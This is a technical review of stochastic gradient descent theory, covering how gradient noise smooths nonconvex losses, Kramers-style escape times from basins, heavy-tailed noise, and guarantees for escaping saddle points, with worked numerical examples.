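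The measurements also do not show that smoothing was necessary. At the points they checked, the unsmoothed gradient already pointed towards the endpoint, so the optimizer did not need noise to escape a basin. They measured whether the inner product was positive but did not estimate c, on which the guaranteed distance depends. The result may also depend on the architecture, because a VGG network, an older design without the shortcut connections of ResNet and DenseNet, did not show the same pattern.

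### A convex part and a rough part

*Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients*, by Vardhan and Stich, assumes a hidden structure in the loss instead of a fixed target. The loss is f = g + h, where g has no spurious minima and h supplies the roughness. The optimizer uses only gradients of f and does not need to separate g from h. The algorithm they analyze, perturbed SGD, is weight perturbation with mini-batch gradients.

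Their condition limits how far the smoothed loss can depart from g:

|∇fₛ(x) − ∇g(x)|² ≤ Δ + m·|∇g(x)|², with m < 1

If Δ is zero, the gradients of fₛ and g always differ by less than the length of g's gradient, so a gradient step on fₛ also goes downhill on g. A positive Δ allows a larger difference where g is nearly flat. The roughness h can be unbounded, as long as smoothing reduces its gradient enough.

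The rates depend on the shape of g. Suppose that g satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, |∇g|² ≥ 2μ(g − g*), where g* is the lowest value of g. Its slope can then vanish only where g is lowest. With a small enough step size, the expected excess of g over g* after T steps is at most

(1 − ημ(1 − m))ᵀ·G₀ + (Δ + ηL_g·σ′²)/(2μ(1 − m))

G₀ is the excess at the start, L_g is the largest curvature of g, and σ′² is the part of the gradient's variance that remains where fₛ is flat. The first term shrinks exponentially, which optimization theorists call linear convergence. The second term is a floor whose noise part falls with the step size, so when Δ is zero, reaching an excess of ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If σ′² is also zero, the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε). But the perturbation contributes to σ′², because gradients at displaced points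 differ from one another. If g is only smooth, the theorem bounds just the average squared gradient of g, and the number of steps can grow like 1/ε². If g is strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ everywhere, the effect of the noise is smaller by a factor of L_g/μ than under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

Vardhan and Stich tested the algorithm on f(x) = x² + 10x·sin(x), with g(x) = x². They started 1,000 runs at random points between −400 and 400, gave each 100 steps, and chose the step size from four values. Plain gradient descent mostly stopped in poor local minima. Runs of perturbed SGD escaped them and gathered near the origin, more so with a radius of 1 than with 0.5.

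The theorem does not explain this result. For this function m = 25·exp(−s²), so m < 1 requires a radius of at least 1.79. At the larger radius tested, m is about 9, and the smoothed function still has infinitely many spurious minima. The randomness of the steps, or steps too long for the iterates to stay in the narrow basins, must have contributed to the escapes. The theorem's target, the minimum of g at x = 0, is also only a spurious minimum of f. Its loss is about 25 above that of the global minima near ±4.7, which is a small error compared with losses of well over 100,000 near the outer starting points.

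### Why the averages part after one step

To extend their results to ordinary SGD, Vardhan and Stich compare it with perturbed SGD without sampling noise, whose displacements are distributed like η times the gradient noise. They state that y and the perturbed optimizer then have the same average position at every step. They prove this for the first step and cite Kleinberg and colleagues for the rest, but that derivation also covers only one step. In an earlier workshop paper, *Escaping Local Minima With Stochastic Noise* (2021), Harshvardhan and Stich go further and offer the equivalence as the reason SGD escapes local minima in practice.

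Starting from the same point, the y of SGD and the position under weight perturbation have the same average after one step but generally not after two. The updates differ only in that y keeps the displacement −ηωₜ, while weight perturbation uses it to compute the gradient and then discards it. After one step, y is therefore more spread out, so the second step averages the slope of f over a different distribution for each method. These average slopes agree for every noise distribution only if the slope is a linear function of position, that is, if f is quadratic.

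The cubic f(x) = x³/3, whose slope is x², shows how large the difference can be. Both methods start at 0, and at each step the noise displaces the point by +s or −s with equal probability. After one step, weight perturbation is at −ηs² and SGD's y is at −ηs² + s or −ηs² − s, so both average −ηs². After the second step, the averages are about −2ηs² and −3ηs². Without noise, neither method would move, because the slope at 0 is zero. The discrepancy of about ηs² is therefore half as large as the whole smoothing effect, about 2ηs², that the identity is supposed to describe.

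The region over which SGD samples the slope grows with further steps, because the displacements in y accumulate until the pull of the basin balances them. In the long run, this region is much wider than the kernel of a single step.

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, show what it takes to remove the extra term. Their method adds fresh noise ξₜ₊₁ to each gradient step and subtracts the previous step's noise ξₜ. In terms of z = x − ξ, the update becomes

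zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇f(zₜ + ξₜ)

which is exactly weight perturbation. They compare it with ordinary added noise on a valley whose floor consists entirely of minima, some flatter than others. The method with subtraction converges to the flattest minimum, whereas ordinary added noise makes the optimizer diverge and noiseless descent stops at a sharper one. SGD does not subtract its old noise, so in this respect it resembles the method that diverges.

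Vardhan and Stich also found in experiments that the average paths of SGD and perturbed SGD nearly coincided on x² + 10x·sin(x) with a radius of 0.1, and on a small classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. On the classifier, perturbed SGD varied much less from run to run than SGD. One would expect the average paths to match closely when the noise is small or the loss is close to quadratic over the distance the noise covers. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, perturbed SGD and SGD had similar curves of training loss and test accuracy over 50 epochs. Since that version of perturbed SGD also used mini-batch gradients, the match does not show that smoothing alone reproduces SGD.

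### A kernel that changes and can vanish

The noise distribution depends on the current weights, so gₜ changes from step to step, and SGD does not descend on any one smoothed function. Letting the radius vary with position does not repair this. In one dimension, the function obtained by blurring f at each point with the local radius s(x) is approximately f + (s²/2)·f″, and its slope is

f′ + (s²/2)·f‴ + s·s′·f″

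The average step of y contains only the first two terms, so it responds to changes in the curvature but not in the noise.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds despite this objection, because it allows a different kernel at every point and requires only that all the resulting slopes point towards the same target. Sato and Iiduka, by contrast, assume that the noise has the same distribution at every step, and they cite experiments that partly support this.

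That assumption fails badly near a perfect fit. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites a bound for models trained on squared error, in which the mean squared length of the noise is at most a constant times the loss. When the loss falls by a factor of 100, the bound on the smoothing radius falls by a factor of 10. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) proves that the noise vanishes at zero loss, so the smoothing does too. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) notes that, unlike sampling noise, the noise in methods that draw the weights at random persists at a perfect fit.

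Because the kernel shrinks as the loss falls, SGD smooths more at bad solutions than at good ones, and it can settle at a perfect fit without any reduction in step size. But it also smooths little around a spurious minimum whose loss is already low. The noise is always a combination of the n examples' gradients, so in a model with more parameters than examples, it never moves the weights in some directions, and the loss is not smoothed along them. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) points out that the usual simplified models of the noise do not capture both its low rank and its disappearance at zero loss.

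### The average and the typical run

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection, that the average position can be far from where SGD usually ends up. In one case of its simplest example, the loss on a random data point is w²/2 or −w², with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at w = 0. With a step size of 1, each SGD step either sets w to 0 or triples it. The average of w grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so after 20 steps it is more than 3,000 times its starting value. But by then w has reached 0, where it stays, in all but about one in a million runs.

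Since this loss is quadratic, the average of y matches descent on the smoothed function at every step and moves away from the maximum. Almost every individual run, however, gets trapped at the maximum. This trapping depends on noise that vanishes at the maximum and a step size large enough for the noise to outweigh the average slope.

Ziyin and colleagues also build a loss with four minima in which the noise vanishes at the two sharper ones. For a suitable noise strength, SGD can converge only to those two, whereas blurring the loss with a fixed kernel would suggest that it favors the flatter ones. In a network with a single hidden neuron, all 1,000 of their runs reached a saddle point at a step size of 0.1, while runs at 0.001 found the global minima.

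They describe these constructions as toy examples far from practice, and the step sizes matter a great deal. Their criticism of one-point convexity applies more broadly. They argue that if smoothing makes a loss one-point convex, the loss must already have been close to a strongly convex one. The ripple on a bowl is such a loss, and the theorem's guarantee can be checked by hand for it.

### The theorem applied to the ripple

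Smoothing the ripple function, x²/2 + 0.1·cos(10x), with radius s changes its slope to x − q·sin(10x), where q = exp(−50s²) is the fraction of the ripple that remains. Because sin(10x)/x never exceeds 10, the smoothed function is one-point convex towards x* = 0 with c = 1 − 10q, which is positive when s is above about 0.215. A radius of 0.245 leaves some margin, and a step size of 0.004 is just within the theorem's limit.

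| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining fraction of the ripple, q | exp(−50s²) | 0.050 |
| Strength of one-point convexity, c | 1 − 10q | 0.503 |
| Largest curvature of f, L | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| Upper limit on the step size | c/L² | 0.0042 |
| Contraction per step, λ | 2ηc − η²L² | 0.00209 |
| Noise per step, b | s²(1 + ηL)² | 0.0654 |
| Guaranteed squared distance | 20b/λ | 627 |

Gaussian noise has no maximum length r, but the proof up to the bound of 20b/λ uses only the mean squared length, so we can replace r with σ and ηr with s. The guaranteed distance is √627, or about 25.

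This guarantee is uninformative here because every spurious minimum lies within 1 unit of the target, so an optimizer that starts in one and never moves already satisfies it. Other radii and step sizes that the theorem allows help little, since the smallest guaranteed distance among them is about 18. The theorem does establish that SGD starting thousands of units away comes back towards the bowl, but on this function noiseless descent also gets to within 1 unit of the origin.

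Part of the looseness comes from the proof, but a direct calculation shows that the underlying problem is real. Ignore the ripple for a moment. On the bowl x²/2, each SGD step multiplies x by 1 − η and adds noise of standard deviation s. Once the spread has settled, its variance V satisfies V = (1 − η)²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(η(2 − η))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the general formula for the variance of x in a basin of curvature k, σ²η/[k(2 − ηk)], which agrees with this one when k is 1. For the settings in the table, the standard deviation of x is about 2.7, which is much less than 25 but about three times the distance to the spurious minima.

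At a fixed smoothing radius s, longer steps reduce the scatter. With s = 0.215, just enough to make the smoothed function convex, the standard deviation is 1.5 at η = 0.01 and 0.69 at η = 0.05. The usual approximation for short steps, s/√(2η), gives 0.68 at η = 0.05, and including the ripple adds only about 0.01. Even with this longer step, the optimizer spends about 30% of its time beyond the barriers at ±0.707 that separate the global minima from the spurious ones. Its average loss is about 0.24, compared with 0.301 at a spurious minimum and −0.055 at a global one. Noise strong enough to smooth out the ripple therefore also scatters the optimizer too widely for it to benefit much from the smoothing. In practice, people lower the step size in stages, which reduces the radius and the scatter together.

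Weight perturbation with the same radius and step size keeps the iterates much closer to the origin. The displacement affects each step only through the gradient, which varies by about 0.7 from one displaced point to another, so the random part of a step is about 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 instead of 0.215. The iterates scatter around the origin by roughly 0.15, well inside the barriers. Vardhan and Stich saw the same contrast in further tests on x² + 10x·sin(x). At low noise, both SGD and perturbed SGD escaped the local minima. As the noise increased, SGD's final positions spread evenly over the whole range, while those of perturbed SGD stayed near the global minima and began to spread only at a radius of 20, the largest tested.

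## How long SGD takes to leave a basin

SGD's noise can also carry it over a barrier, even when the blur of a single step is much too narrow to remove the basin. The physicist Hendrik Kramers studied the same kind of escape in 1940, when he calculated how long a particle jostled by heat stays in a hollow. That time depends mainly on the depth of the hollow divided by the temperature.

### Climbing against the slope

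Suppose that f has a single parameter and the noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. If the steps are small, the optimizer needs many of them to climb out of the basin, and the gradient pulls it back at each one.

To see how unlikely this is, let one step last a time η, so that M steps last Δt = ηM. Over these steps the gradient moves the parameter by −f′(x)Δt, and the noise adds a random displacement with variance M·η²σ² = ησ²Δt. An optimizer that climbs at speed ẋ moves by ẋΔt, so the noise has to supply (ẋ + f′)Δt. The probability of such a displacement is roughly

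exp(−(ẋ + f′)²Δt/(2ησ²))

The probabilities of successive stretches multiply, so the exponent for the whole climb is −1/(2ησ²) times the integral of (ẋ + f′)² over time. Rewriting the square shows how small this integral can be:

(ẋ + f′)² = (ẋ − f′)² + 4f′ẋ

The product f′ẋ is the rate at which the loss rises, so the last term integrates to four times the depth, however the optimizer climbs. The other term is zero if ẋ = f′, which means climbing exactly as fast as noiseless descent would come down. The likeliest escape is therefore a descent run backwards, and its probability is about exp(−2·depth/(ησ²)). SGD needs about the inverse of that number of attempts:

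escape time ∼ exp(2·depth/(ησ²))

Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, use the same rearrangement to prove that the minimum action needed to leave a quadratic basin is twice the rise in the loss. The escape-time law holds in the limit of small noise.

The exponent makes the escape time very sensitive to the batch size and step size. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, doubling the batch size doubles the exponent, and so does halving the step size. If the exponent is 10 at a batch size of 32, the exponential is about 22,000, and at a batch size of 64 it is about 485 million.

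A full estimate also needs the factor in front of the exponential. With one parameter, the number of steps is about

2π/(η·√(k₁k₂)) · exp(2·depth/(ησ²))

where k₁ is the curvature at the minimum and k₂ is the strength of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. With many parameters, the factor also contains the square root of a ratio of determinants, as Xie and colleagues show. It compares the product of all the curvatures at the pass with the same product at the minimum. Suppose that 100 directions besides the escape direction each curve twice as strongly at the pass as at the minimum. The narrower pass then makes escape 2⁵⁰ times slower, a factor of about 10¹⁵, although the depth of the basin is the same.

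### Over the rim or through it

The function x²/2 + 0.1·cos(10x), a bowl with a ripple, can be used to distinguish climbing over a barrier from the effect of smoothing. Its spurious minima at ±0.842 lie only 0.020 below their barriers, but an optimizer in a global minimum has to climb 0.376 to reach a spurious basin. The table shows results from the one-parameter formula with a step size of 0.05.

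| Noise σ | One-step smoothing radius | Spurious minima after smoothing | Exponent for leaving them | Steps to leave a spurious basin | Steps to return from a global one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.015 | remain | 8.8 | 130,000 | over 10⁷⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | remain | 3.2 | 470 | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 0.05 | remain | 0.8 | 45 | 50 million |
| 2 | 0.1 | gone | 0.2 | 25 | 670 |

With σ = 1, SGD leaves the spurious basin in about 45 steps. Smoothing cannot explain this, because the smoothed function with a radius of 0.05 still has a spurious minimum behind a barrier of 0.007, and noiseless descent would stay there forever. SGD instead climbs over the barrier and then remains in the global basins for tens of millions of steps. The barrier in the other direction is 19 times as high, so noise of this strength favors the deeper basins. Doubling σ makes the smoothing radius large enough to erase the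 spurious minima, but SGD then returns to their region every few hundred steps.

In SGD with one parameter, any noise strong enough to smooth a basin away also lets SGD climb out of it quickly, while weaker noise may let it climb out without smoothing anything away. The smoothing radius s equals ησ, so the exponent 2·depth/(ησ²) can be written as 2·depth·η/s². If a basin's rim lies a distance w from its minimum and its curvature never exceeds k, its depth is at most kw²/2, and the exponent is at most ηk·(w/s)². Steps are stable only if ηk is below 2, so once s is comparable to w, the exponent is at most about 2 and escape is quick. Random-direction search with a well-averaged gradient, by contrast, can get past a barrier by smoothing it away, even if it would never climb it.

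The two accounts come closer together if the blur includes the displacements that build up over many steps. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, follow the average position m of many SGD runs and their covariance C. They find that m descends approximately on

f(m) + ½·tr(C·H(m))

This is the small-radius smoothing formula with the accumulated spread in place of the one-step kernel. In the ripple's spurious basin with σ = 1, Liu and colleagues' formula for a quadratic basin gives a spread of about 0.068, close to the radius of 0.071 at which the spurious minimum disappears. However, the approximation assumes that the positions are nearly Gaussian. Schmid and Murray find that it fails when they are not, and the distribution is far from Gaussian once some runs have left a basin and others are still inside.

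### A landscape with several basins

An optimizer that leaves one basin may land in another, so the time to reach the global minimum depends on the whole landscape. Azizian and colleagues describe the landscape as a graph whose nodes are the points where the gradient is zero. An edge joins two nodes if a path of noiseless descent connects them. Each edge has a weight of zero in the downhill direction and 2·rise/σ² in the uphill direction. The uphill weight is the exponent from the climbing argument without its factor of 1/η.

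In their test function, the three-hump camel, SGD starts near the middle minimum, where the loss is 0. The pass towards the global minimum is about 1.6 high. On the other side, a pass only about 0.8 high leads to a second spurious minimum with a loss of about −3.3. One might expect the climb of 1.6 to set the time, but the mean time to reach the global minimum is instead about

exp(2·(1.6 + 3.3)/(ησ²))

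The optimizer usually crosses the lower pass first, then moves back and forth between the two spurious basins, spending nearly all its time in the deeper one. It can start the final climb only from the middle basin, which it rarely visits. The wait for that climb grows like exp(2·1.6/(ησ²)), and the rarity of the visits multiplies the wait by exp(2·3.3/(ησ²)).

If the pass to the deeper basin were higher than the other pass, fewer runs would fall in, but those that did would stay there longer. These two effects cancel in the exponent, so the same formula holds. The deepest trap the optimizer might enter therefore determines the mean escape time, even if many runs take an easier route.

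Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction with added Gaussian noise of σ = 50. For each of several step sizes η, they made 500 runs and counted the steps until SGD came within 0.01 of the global minimum. They plotted the logarithm of the mean time against 1/η. A fitted straight line had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the predicted slope had an R² of 0.97. The times also formed two clusters, roughly matching the runs that went straight to the global minimum and those that fell into the trap. The test confirms the slope but not the number of steps, because the researchers fitted the line's intercept to the data. It also didn't use noise from sampling data.

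Their general theorem has the same limitation. For a small enough step size η, the mean time lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η), where the energy E is the cost computed from the graph and ε is any chosen tolerance. The bounds differ by a factor of exp(2ε/η), which grows as η shrinks, so the theorem determines the exponent but leaves the number of steps very uncertain. It also does not specify how small η has to be. Finally, it requires some noise in every direction at every point, a condition that fails for networks that fit their data perfectly.

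A refinement of the theorem deals with shallow minima. It also requires that the noise never fall below a certain level, and it works best if the noise is nearly equally strong everywhere. The energy E is then at most about 2/σ² times the highest climb on the best route to a global minimum, starting from the worst trap the optimizer is likely to enter. The climb to each pass is measured from the minimum just before it or from the trap where the route began, whichever is lower, so a rising staircase of shallow basins counts as one deep basin. If all the traps are shallow in this sense, E is small. If there are no spurious minima, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially in 1/η.

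Even a small E can matter, because the noise that helps SGD escape also keeps it from settling. In a quadratic basin with d parameters, noise raises the average loss by about dησ²/4. Keeping this excess below 0.01 with 1,000 parameters requires ησ² to be at most 0.00004, which gives the escape time for a barrier of 0.02 an exponent of 1,000. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) derives the same conflict and shows that the escape time is exponential in d when SGD has to end near the global minimum. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on some functions made of many independent low-dimensional parts, SGD takes exponentially many steps in d at any fixed small step size but only polynomially many with a decreasing one.

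### Where the small-noise formula stops being accurate

The exponential law is reliable when the exponent is much larger than 1. For smaller exponents, the factor in front of the exponential (the prefactor) matters more. On the ripple with σ = 1, the formula gives 45 steps, the product of an exponential factor of 2.2 and a prefactor of about 20. This estimate is still reasonably accurate, since a numerical calculation for the small-step limit gives about 50 steps to reach the bottom of the neighbouring global basin.

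The exponential is a far worse estimate of the escape time for the basin 100 units wide and 0.01 deep from the one-parameter example at the start. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the exponent is 2 and the exponential is about 7, but the optimizer needs tens of millions of steps to drift to the rim. Depth controls the escape time only when the climb, rather than the distance, is what slows the optimizer. For the same reason, a smaller exponent does not guarantee a faster escape. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026) compares the exponents of two training methods and proves that the method with the smaller exponent escapes sooner only when the step size is small enough.

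Kramers' theory is also inaccurate for long steps, because it treats the path as continuous. This approximation requires ηk to be small, where η is the step size and k is the curvature. When ηk exceeds 2, even noiseless descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step and leaves the basin. Schmid and Murray point out that continuous models of SGD have no such threshold, so they keep the finite step size in their own equations to include it. They also find that variation in the curvature from batch to batch lowers the threshold.

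The law is hard to test in networks with many parameters, as one experiment shows. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and a penalty on large weights. The penalty creates a trap in which the network has learned only one of the two features in the data. From a random start, training reached the best solution in about 10 epochs. From inside the trap, it took about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. When they varied the step size η tenfold, the logarithm of the escape time was linear in B/η, with an R² of 0.991. They kept the batch size B at 64, so the experiment tests the dependence on η but not on B.

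The slope of that line gave a barrier of 0.15, while the lowest path out of the trap rises by only about 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the other 169 directions. But in the formula for noise that is equally strong in all directions, those directions change the factor in front of the exponential, not the slope. A simpler possible explanation is an error in the temperature, which they know only to be proportional to η/B. The straight line is good evidence for an exponential law, but the slope gives the barrier height only if the noise strength is also known.

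### Noise that follows the curvature and the loss

The climbing argument also covers noise whose strength varies with position. With one parameter, the exponent in the escape time becomes the integral of 2f′(x)/(ησ²(x)) from the bottom of the basin to the top of the barrier, so the same rise in loss adds less to the exponent where the noise is stronger.

Xie and colleagues assume that the noise variance along the escape direction equals the curvature divided by B, with one value near the minimum and another near the pass. If a share q of the climb happens at the first level and the rest at the second, the exponent is

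(2B·depth/η)·(q/k₁ + (1 − q)/k₂)

Doubling both curvatures therefore halves the exponent. In simulations on a standard test function, escape times correlated at more than 0.99 with the predicted dependence on sharpness, batch size and step size. Xie and colleagues also found that the theory described escapes that took from 50 to 100,000 steps. The theory assumes that the noise is weak and that the optimizer has had time to spread out inside the basin. These assumptions are more plausible for slow escapes than for fast ones.

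Ibayashi and Imaizumi find that curvature has a weaker effect, with an exponent proportional to the depth divided by the square root of the curvature. Their measure of how hard a climb is divides by the square root of the noise covariance, while the derivation above divides by the variance itself and agrees with Xie and colleagues.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, add that the noise grows with the loss. For a model trained on squared error, the gradient of one example is its error times the gradient of the network's output. Larger errors therefore mean larger gradients and more noise. Near a minimum, they approximate the noise covariance as 2f·H/B. Substituting 2fk/B for σ² in the integral makes the exponent

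(B/(ηk))·ln(f at the pass/f at the minimum)

so the escape time is the ratio of the two losses raised to the power B/(ηk). The full formula adds 1 − n/2 to this power, where n is the number of sharp directions at the minimum.

SGD takes much longer to leave a spurious minimum of low loss than an equally deep one of high loss, because the escape time depends on the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the bottom. For example, two basins of depth 0.1 with losses of 0.1 and 0.01 at the bottom have ratios of 2 and 11. If B/(ηk) is 10, these ratios contribute factors of about 1,000 and 26 billion to the escape time. Having more sharp directions shortens the escape time, and at the same B/(ηk), a minimum with more than 22 of them cannot trap SGD at all.

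The escape time in this result is a power law in the ratio of the losses. The step size η appears in the exponent, so the escape time still grows exponentially with 1/η. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) incorrectly describes the result as a power law in the step size.

### Minima too sharp to hold SGD

When the model fits the data perfectly, the loss is zero, so the ratio is infinite and SGD never leaves once it reaches the minimum exactly. But it may be unable to settle there. The noise is weak near the minimum and grows as SGD moves away, and this feedback can drive SGD out without an unlikely sequence of noisy steps.

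*The alignment property of SGD noise* works out when this happens. For a model that fits its data perfectly, the average loss near the minimum grows at each step by a factor of at least

η²·μ₀·‖H‖²/B

Here ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, and μ₀ measures how well the noise matches the approximation 2f·H/B and equals 1 when the match is perfect. The minimum is unstable if the factor is above 1, so SGD can settle only where ‖H‖ is at most √(B/μ₀)/η.

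Suppose that η = 0.1, B = 100, μ₀ = 1, and the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues equal to 19 and the rest equal to zero. Gradient descent without noise is stable because the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η = 20. Under SGD, the average loss grows by a factor of at least 3.6 per step, so it rises from one millionth to 1 in at most 11 steps. This time depends on the logarithm of the starting loss, not on the depth of the basin.

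The direction of the noise matters as much as its strength. If the same total variance were spread evenly over a million parameters, nearly all of it would push along flat directions, and the guaranteed growth factor would be 10,000 times smaller. The noise must also get stronger as the loss grows, because if the noise is bounded and noiseless descent is stable, the average loss rises by at most a fixed amount per step.

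The experiments used noiseless gradient descent to find a sharp minimum and then switched to SGD with the same step size, so that only noise could cause an escape. All the small models reached a region of high loss within ten steps. VGG-19 and ResNet-110, two image classifiers, also escaped exponentially fast.

This is the fastest escape in the literature on SGD, but it is escape from global minima with zero loss. It helps to explain which of these minima SGD can settle in, but explains little about how SGD leaves spurious ones. The theory also bounds the average loss over runs, which a few runs can dominate. In an example from Ziyin and colleagues, the average moved away from a point that trapped nearly every run.

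### Escape by a single jump

All these accounts build an escape out of moderate noise. If very large values are not too rare, one of them can throw the optimizer over the rim in a single step. Suppose that the probability of noise larger than z falls like (σ/z)^α, with α between 1 and 2 and σ now a scale, since such noise has no finite variance. A step leaves a basin whose rim is a distance a away if the noise exceeds about a/η, which has a probability of about (ησ/a)^α. The escape time is then about

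(a/(ησ))^α

When gradient noise is heavy-tailed, SGD can leave a basin in one large jump instead of climbing out, so the escape time depends on the basin's width and not its depth. The time grows as the width raised to the power α, the tail index of the noise. With α = 1.5, SGD takes about 32 times as long to leave a basin ten times as wide.

*First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019) gives conditions on the step size under which SGD shares this behaviour with the corresponding continuous process. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that, in a landscape with two valleys, the ratio of the times spent in them equals the ratio of their widths raised to the power α.

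Many training runs clip their gradients, which limits the length of each step, so leaving a wide basin can take several large jumps in quick succession. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), the escape time is of order 1/η^(1 + (α − 1)l), where η is the step size, α is the tail index of the noise and l is the smallest number of jumps that suffices. With η = 0.01 and α = 1.5, escape takes on the order of 1,000 steps for one jump, 10,000 for two and 100,000 for three. Clipping therefore strengthens the preference for wide basins. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) concludes that, as the step size shrinks, clipped SGD with heavy-tailed noise spends almost all its time at wide minima. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to where the optimizer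 leaves a basin.

Researchers dispute whether gradient noise has such heavy tails. The early evidence came from treating the coordinates of a single gradient as samples from one distribution. Xie and colleagues point out that coordinates with very different variances can look heavy-tailed together even if each is Gaussian. When they compared gradients across mini-batches instead, the noise looked Gaussian for batches larger than 16. *The alignment property of SGD noise* also objects that a basin's volume grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so a theory based on basin size has trouble explaining fast escape in large networks.

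### Measured noise

Measurements of real networks support a link between noise and curvature, but not simple proportionality. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared the noise covariance with the Hessian along its 100 sharpest directions. If the two matrices had the same eigenvectors, the noise along different Hessian eigenvectors would be uncorrelated. The average correlation was about 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise, so the eigenvectors match closely but not exactly.

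Zhang and colleagues also explain why the noise covariance cannot equal H/B. Curvature has units of loss divided by squared weight, while the covariance has units of squared loss divided by squared weight, so any constant of proportionality between them must have units of loss. The approximation of Mori and colleagues has the right units because it contains the loss f, and their experiments confirmed that the noise grows in proportion to the loss. In the experiments in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, the alignment factor μ of a convolutional network fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the network grew more than a hundredfold.

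Within a single fully connected layer, Zhang and colleagues find that the noise variance along a direction is proportional to its curvature raised to a power γ between 1 and 2. For squared error, γ is about 1, as Mori and colleagues assume, but it is above 1 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. If the same rule held across basins, doubling the curvature would divide the escape exponent by 2^γ, or as much as 4, and SGD would avoid sharp basins even more strongly than Xie and colleagues predict. But the fits compare directions at one point in parameter space, whereas escape time depends on the noise all the way up to the pass, where few researchers have measured it.

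The pattern also appears in models other than image classifiers. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a positive correlation between gradient noise and curvature for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and finds it in various layers. Both the gradient noise and the sharpness fell during training, so escape should become slower over time. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) studies the scatter of the weights in small networks and in a language model with 6.6 million parameters. It treats sharp and flat directions separately because the scatter follows different laws in each.

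## Guarantees for functions with shallow spurious minima

The escape-time formulas depend on the depth of every basin, which nobody knows for a large network. Other theorems bound the number of steps for every function in a given class. The class cannot contain all smooth functions, because finding the lowest point of an arbitrary one is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect any general method to need exponentially many steps. The known guarantees cover saddle points and shallow spurious minima, with a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, where ε is the accuracy.

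### Why saddle points are easier to leave

The gradient drives most of the escape from a saddle point. If the loss curves downward with strength k along one direction, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the saddle along that direction by 1 + ηk. With ηk = 0.01, a displacement of one millionth grows to 1 in about 1,400 steps without any further noise, and a displacement ten times smaller takes only about 230 steps more. In a basin where the loss curves upward with strength k, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk, so the gradient shrinks any displacement that the noise causes. Noise ten times weaker makes the exponent of the escape time from a basin 100 times larger.

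*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) proves both halves of this contrast for a version of SGD that adds a random vector of length 1 to every gradient, assuming that every saddle is strict. Near a saddle, the average loss falls by an amount proportional to η within about 1/η steps. Near a local minimum, the optimizer stays within a distance of about √η for at least about 1/η² steps. With η = 0.001, and ignoring constants, it leaves a saddle within a thousand steps but stays near a minimum for at least a million. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the optimizer gets close to some local minimum. That was enough for the problem the paper set out to solve, because every local minimum of that problem is a valid solution.

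Noise does make a difference at saddles. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) showed that noiseless descent from ordinary random starting points can need exponentially many steps. Very little noise prevents this. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) run noiseless descent and add one small random displacement whenever the gradient becomes small. The displacements that leave descent stuck form a thin sheet across the ball of possible displacements, so a random one rarely lands there. The algorithm finds an *approximate local minimum*, a point where the gradient's length is at most ε and no direction has a curvature below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how much the Hessian changes per unit of distance. Degenerate saddles also meet this definition. The number of steps is about L·(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² times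 log⁴ d, where L is the largest curvature, x₀ the starting point and f* the lowest loss.

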